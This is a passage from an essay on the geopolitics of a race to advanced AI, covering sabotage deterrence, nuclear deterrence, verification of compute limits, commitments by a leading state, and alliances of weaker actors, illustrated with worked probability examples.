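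The risk that sabotage will start a war makes the threat of sabotage more frightening but also harder to carry out. If sabotage has a one in four chance of starting a war in which each side would lose 20, the leader will stop once it puts the chance of sabotage above about 63 per cent. But the side considering sabotage also faces an expected loss of 5 from war. If it would lose 10 by being dominated, sabotage is worthwhile only if it is more than 50 per cent sure that the leader is about to dominate it. Early signs of a bid for domination may never make it that sure.

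Hendrycks and Khoja think deterrence would be useful even against a state determined to race, because that state would have to spend resources protecting its project and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. *Against racing to AGI* expects deterrence to slow AI development rather than stop it permanently. It also warns that if projects became very hard to hack or sabotage, states could threaten them only with missiles, and that this situation would be dangerously unstable.

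A leader might tolerate this arrangement if its rivals could already disable its projects and protecting them would take years. Once it could defend its data centres, it would be tempted to do so. Wildeford and Delaney describe this alternative for the United States, which would harden its projects, conceal their progress and threaten massive retaliation against anyone who attacked them. The small country can do little to influence whether the leader tolerates the arrangement or defends itself, because it lacks the hackers and missiles to threaten anybody. It gains only indirectly, if the great powers stop each other from becoming dominant.

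### What nuclear weapons still protect

Nuclear deterrence, an older kind of mutual threat, may matter more. Fearon expects nuclear weapons to protect their owners even against a rival with superintelligence. Tan gives a formula for when a nuclear first strike would be worthwhile. If the attacker's only possible loss is from retaliation, the prize must be greater than (1 − π)*D*/π, where π is the chance of destroying the rival's weapons before it can retaliate and *D* is the damage from retaliation.

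| Chance of preventing retaliation (π) | Smallest prize that justifies a strike, if retaliation costs 100 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 100 |
| 90% | 11 |
| 99% | 1 |

AI that raised the chance of a successful attack from 50 to 99 per cent would make attacking far more tempting. But Fearon doubts that a leader could ever trust such an estimate. The attack would have to destroy all of the rival's nuclear forces at about the same time, and nobody could test the plan on the real target. The defender could also add decoys, move submarines into large lakes or smuggle warheads into the attacker's country, where even a perfect missile shield would not stop them.

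Tan's model of the race to AGI assumes that the first owner dominates everyone, with no threat of a second strike. If Fearon is right, that assumption fails against a nuclear-armed state. North Korea has about 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which depends on strength and skill, and a nuclear crisis to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk. A weaker state can therefore prevail in a nuclear crisis if it cares more about the outcome.

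Nuclear deterrence is the strongest reason to doubt that a lead in AI would let one country rule all the others, but it does not protect companies, ordinary people or countries without nuclear weapons. A small country could seek protection from a nuclear-armed ally, but it would then depend on that ally. Even a nuclear-armed government would struggle to convince anyone that it would start a nuclear war over a company raising the price of running its hospitals.

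Mistaken beliefs could also cause the war that Fearon considers irrational. Karl Mueller of RAND, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that leaders' decisions to attack depend on what they expect AI to do, even if those expectations are wrong. He advises the country that is ahead to avoid exaggerating AI's military promise, but AI companies attract investment by exaggerating it.

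### Agreements that rivals can check

An agreement could limit the development of AI or ban certain uses of it. If rivals could check that everyone was obeying, each would have less reason to race out of fear that the others were cheating. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, suggests in the same collection that inspectors track computing power. A chip can do only so many calculations per second, and a few companies make the most advanced chips, so inspectors should be able to learn where most of them are and how they have been used.

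For example, suppose a country has a million advanced chips and that training a forbidden model would take 100,000 of them three months. If inspectors can account for 95 per cent of the chips, the other 50,000 could train the model in six months. If they can account for only 80 per cent, the other 200,000 could train it in six weeks. Better accounting gives rivals more time to notice a violation, but that time shrinks as developers learn to train the same model with less computing power. Brundage also accepts that inspectors could never check every small AI system.

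One proposal would let other countries punish a country that breaks an AI agreement. They could stop selling it chips, switch off its existing chips remotely, impose tariffs or, in extreme cases, threaten military action. Countries that comply could get early access to new AI products. However, if the leading state controlled the remote switches, it could shut down the chips that a small country's hospitals rely on as well as those used for a forbidden project. Requiring several rival states to approve each shutdown would make the small country safer, but it would also slow the response to a real emergency.

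Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also in the collection, doubt that ordinary arms control can work for AI. The same system can run a supply chain or a swarm of drones, so an inspection thorough enough to reveal a weapon would also reveal business and military secrets. They propose instead that the leading states and companies adopt common standards that make military AI recognizably different from civilian AI, for instance by requiring special hardware. Companies might join because only members could sell to governments. Vaynman and Volpe call this group an "AI cartel", and like other cartels it could harm outsiders. The five actors could use its meetings to protect one another and exclude the small country.

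### Promises that a leader can't take back

Even with limits on computing power, a rival may not know what the leader will do with the AI it already has. *Demonstrating Restraint* explores how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use such AI to threaten their survival. A gesture of goodwill would prove little even if it required a large sacrifice, because an aggressive leader would make the same sacrifice. It has even more to gain than a restrained leader from avoiding an early attack by rivals. A public promise is also weak, since a strong enough leader can ignore its reputation. The leader would have a material reason to keep its promise if it deposited assets that it would lose by breaking it. But there may be no deposit large enough to outweigh the chance to dominate the world, and a new government could have different aims.

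Even a weak promise by the leader not to misuse its advantage could avert a war. Suppose that a rival would lose 10 if it were dominated and 3 if it fought a preventive war, so it attacks if it puts the chance of being dominated above 30 per cent. If it is certain that the leader will gain a decisive advantage, the promise must persuade it that the chance of misuse is below 30 per cent. But if it thinks there is only a 50 per cent chance that AI can provide such an advantage, and a 70 per cent chance that the leader would get it first if so, the promise only has to persuade it that the chance of misuse is below about 86 per cent.

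That would prevent a war but not domination, since the leader would keep its power over the rival. *Demonstrating Restraint* considers limiting that power with AI systems that would refuse to help destroy another country's independence, even if their owner ordered it. Rivals would need to know that every such system would refuse, that nobody had retrained it, and that no secret system existed. Each new system that the AI helped build would also have to refuse, and the refusal would have to cover inventions that people could turn into weapons without further help from AI. Developers can't yet make AI refuse requests reliably. If they learned to make a refusal permanent, they might be unable to correct a mistake they had made in it.

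### Alliances of the weaker actors

Weaker actors can restrain a leader by promising to defend each other. Suppose the leading company has 40 per cent of the power and each of the other four has 15 per cent. Together, the four have 60 per cent. If one stays neutral, the other three still have 45 per cent, more than the leader. But if one joins the leader, their side has 55 per cent, so the leader needs to win over only one company. That company would take a great risk, since the leader could turn on it after defeating the rest, but it might accept if it expected another member to betray the alliance first.

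AI could make the alliance harder to break. Each member could have its systems stop trading with the leader as soon as the leader attacked any of the others, if the others' systems would do the same. Members could inspect one another's systems beforehand to check this. The plan works only if members can't order their systems to drop it, but a response that nobody can cancel is dangerous if the system mistakes an accident for an attack. Members would be wise to automate only mild penalties, such as a halt in chip sales, and leave decisions about war to people.

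### When a leader would sign

In any of these agreements, the leader has to give up some chance of dominating everyone. Suppose five actors could race for domination, where winning is worth 1, losing is worth 0, and the race has a 20 per cent chance of ruining them all. An agreement that prevents this ruin can divide the prize among them. The next table shows the smallest share each actor would accept as the leader's chance of winning grows, assuming the other four have equal chances.

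| Leader's chance of winning if the race doesn't end in ruin | Smallest share the leader would accept | Smallest share each of the others would accept |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16% | 16% |
| 60% | 48% | 8% |
| 95% | 76% | 1% |

In each row, the smallest acceptable shares add up to 80 per cent, so there is always a deal that all five prefer to racing. But an equal split of 20 per cent each is acceptable to everyone only in the first row. The weaker actors therefore have good reason to seek an agreement before anyone knows who will win.

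An early agreement still faces the commitment problem, because an actor whose chance of winning rises from 20 to 95 per cent will want to go back on an equal split. The agreement has to limit the leader's growth or keep its data centres open to inspection and sabotage by the others, so that its chance of winning can't rise that far while the terms stay the same.

The small country isn't one of the five, so it gets no share in this calculation. To get one, it would have to offer something that at least one of them wants, such as minerals, customers or a neutral place for inspectors to work. It also has to bargain while the five still compete for its help and before automation makes its workers and customers unnecessary. If it waits until they have settled their dispute, it may have to accept whatever they decide.
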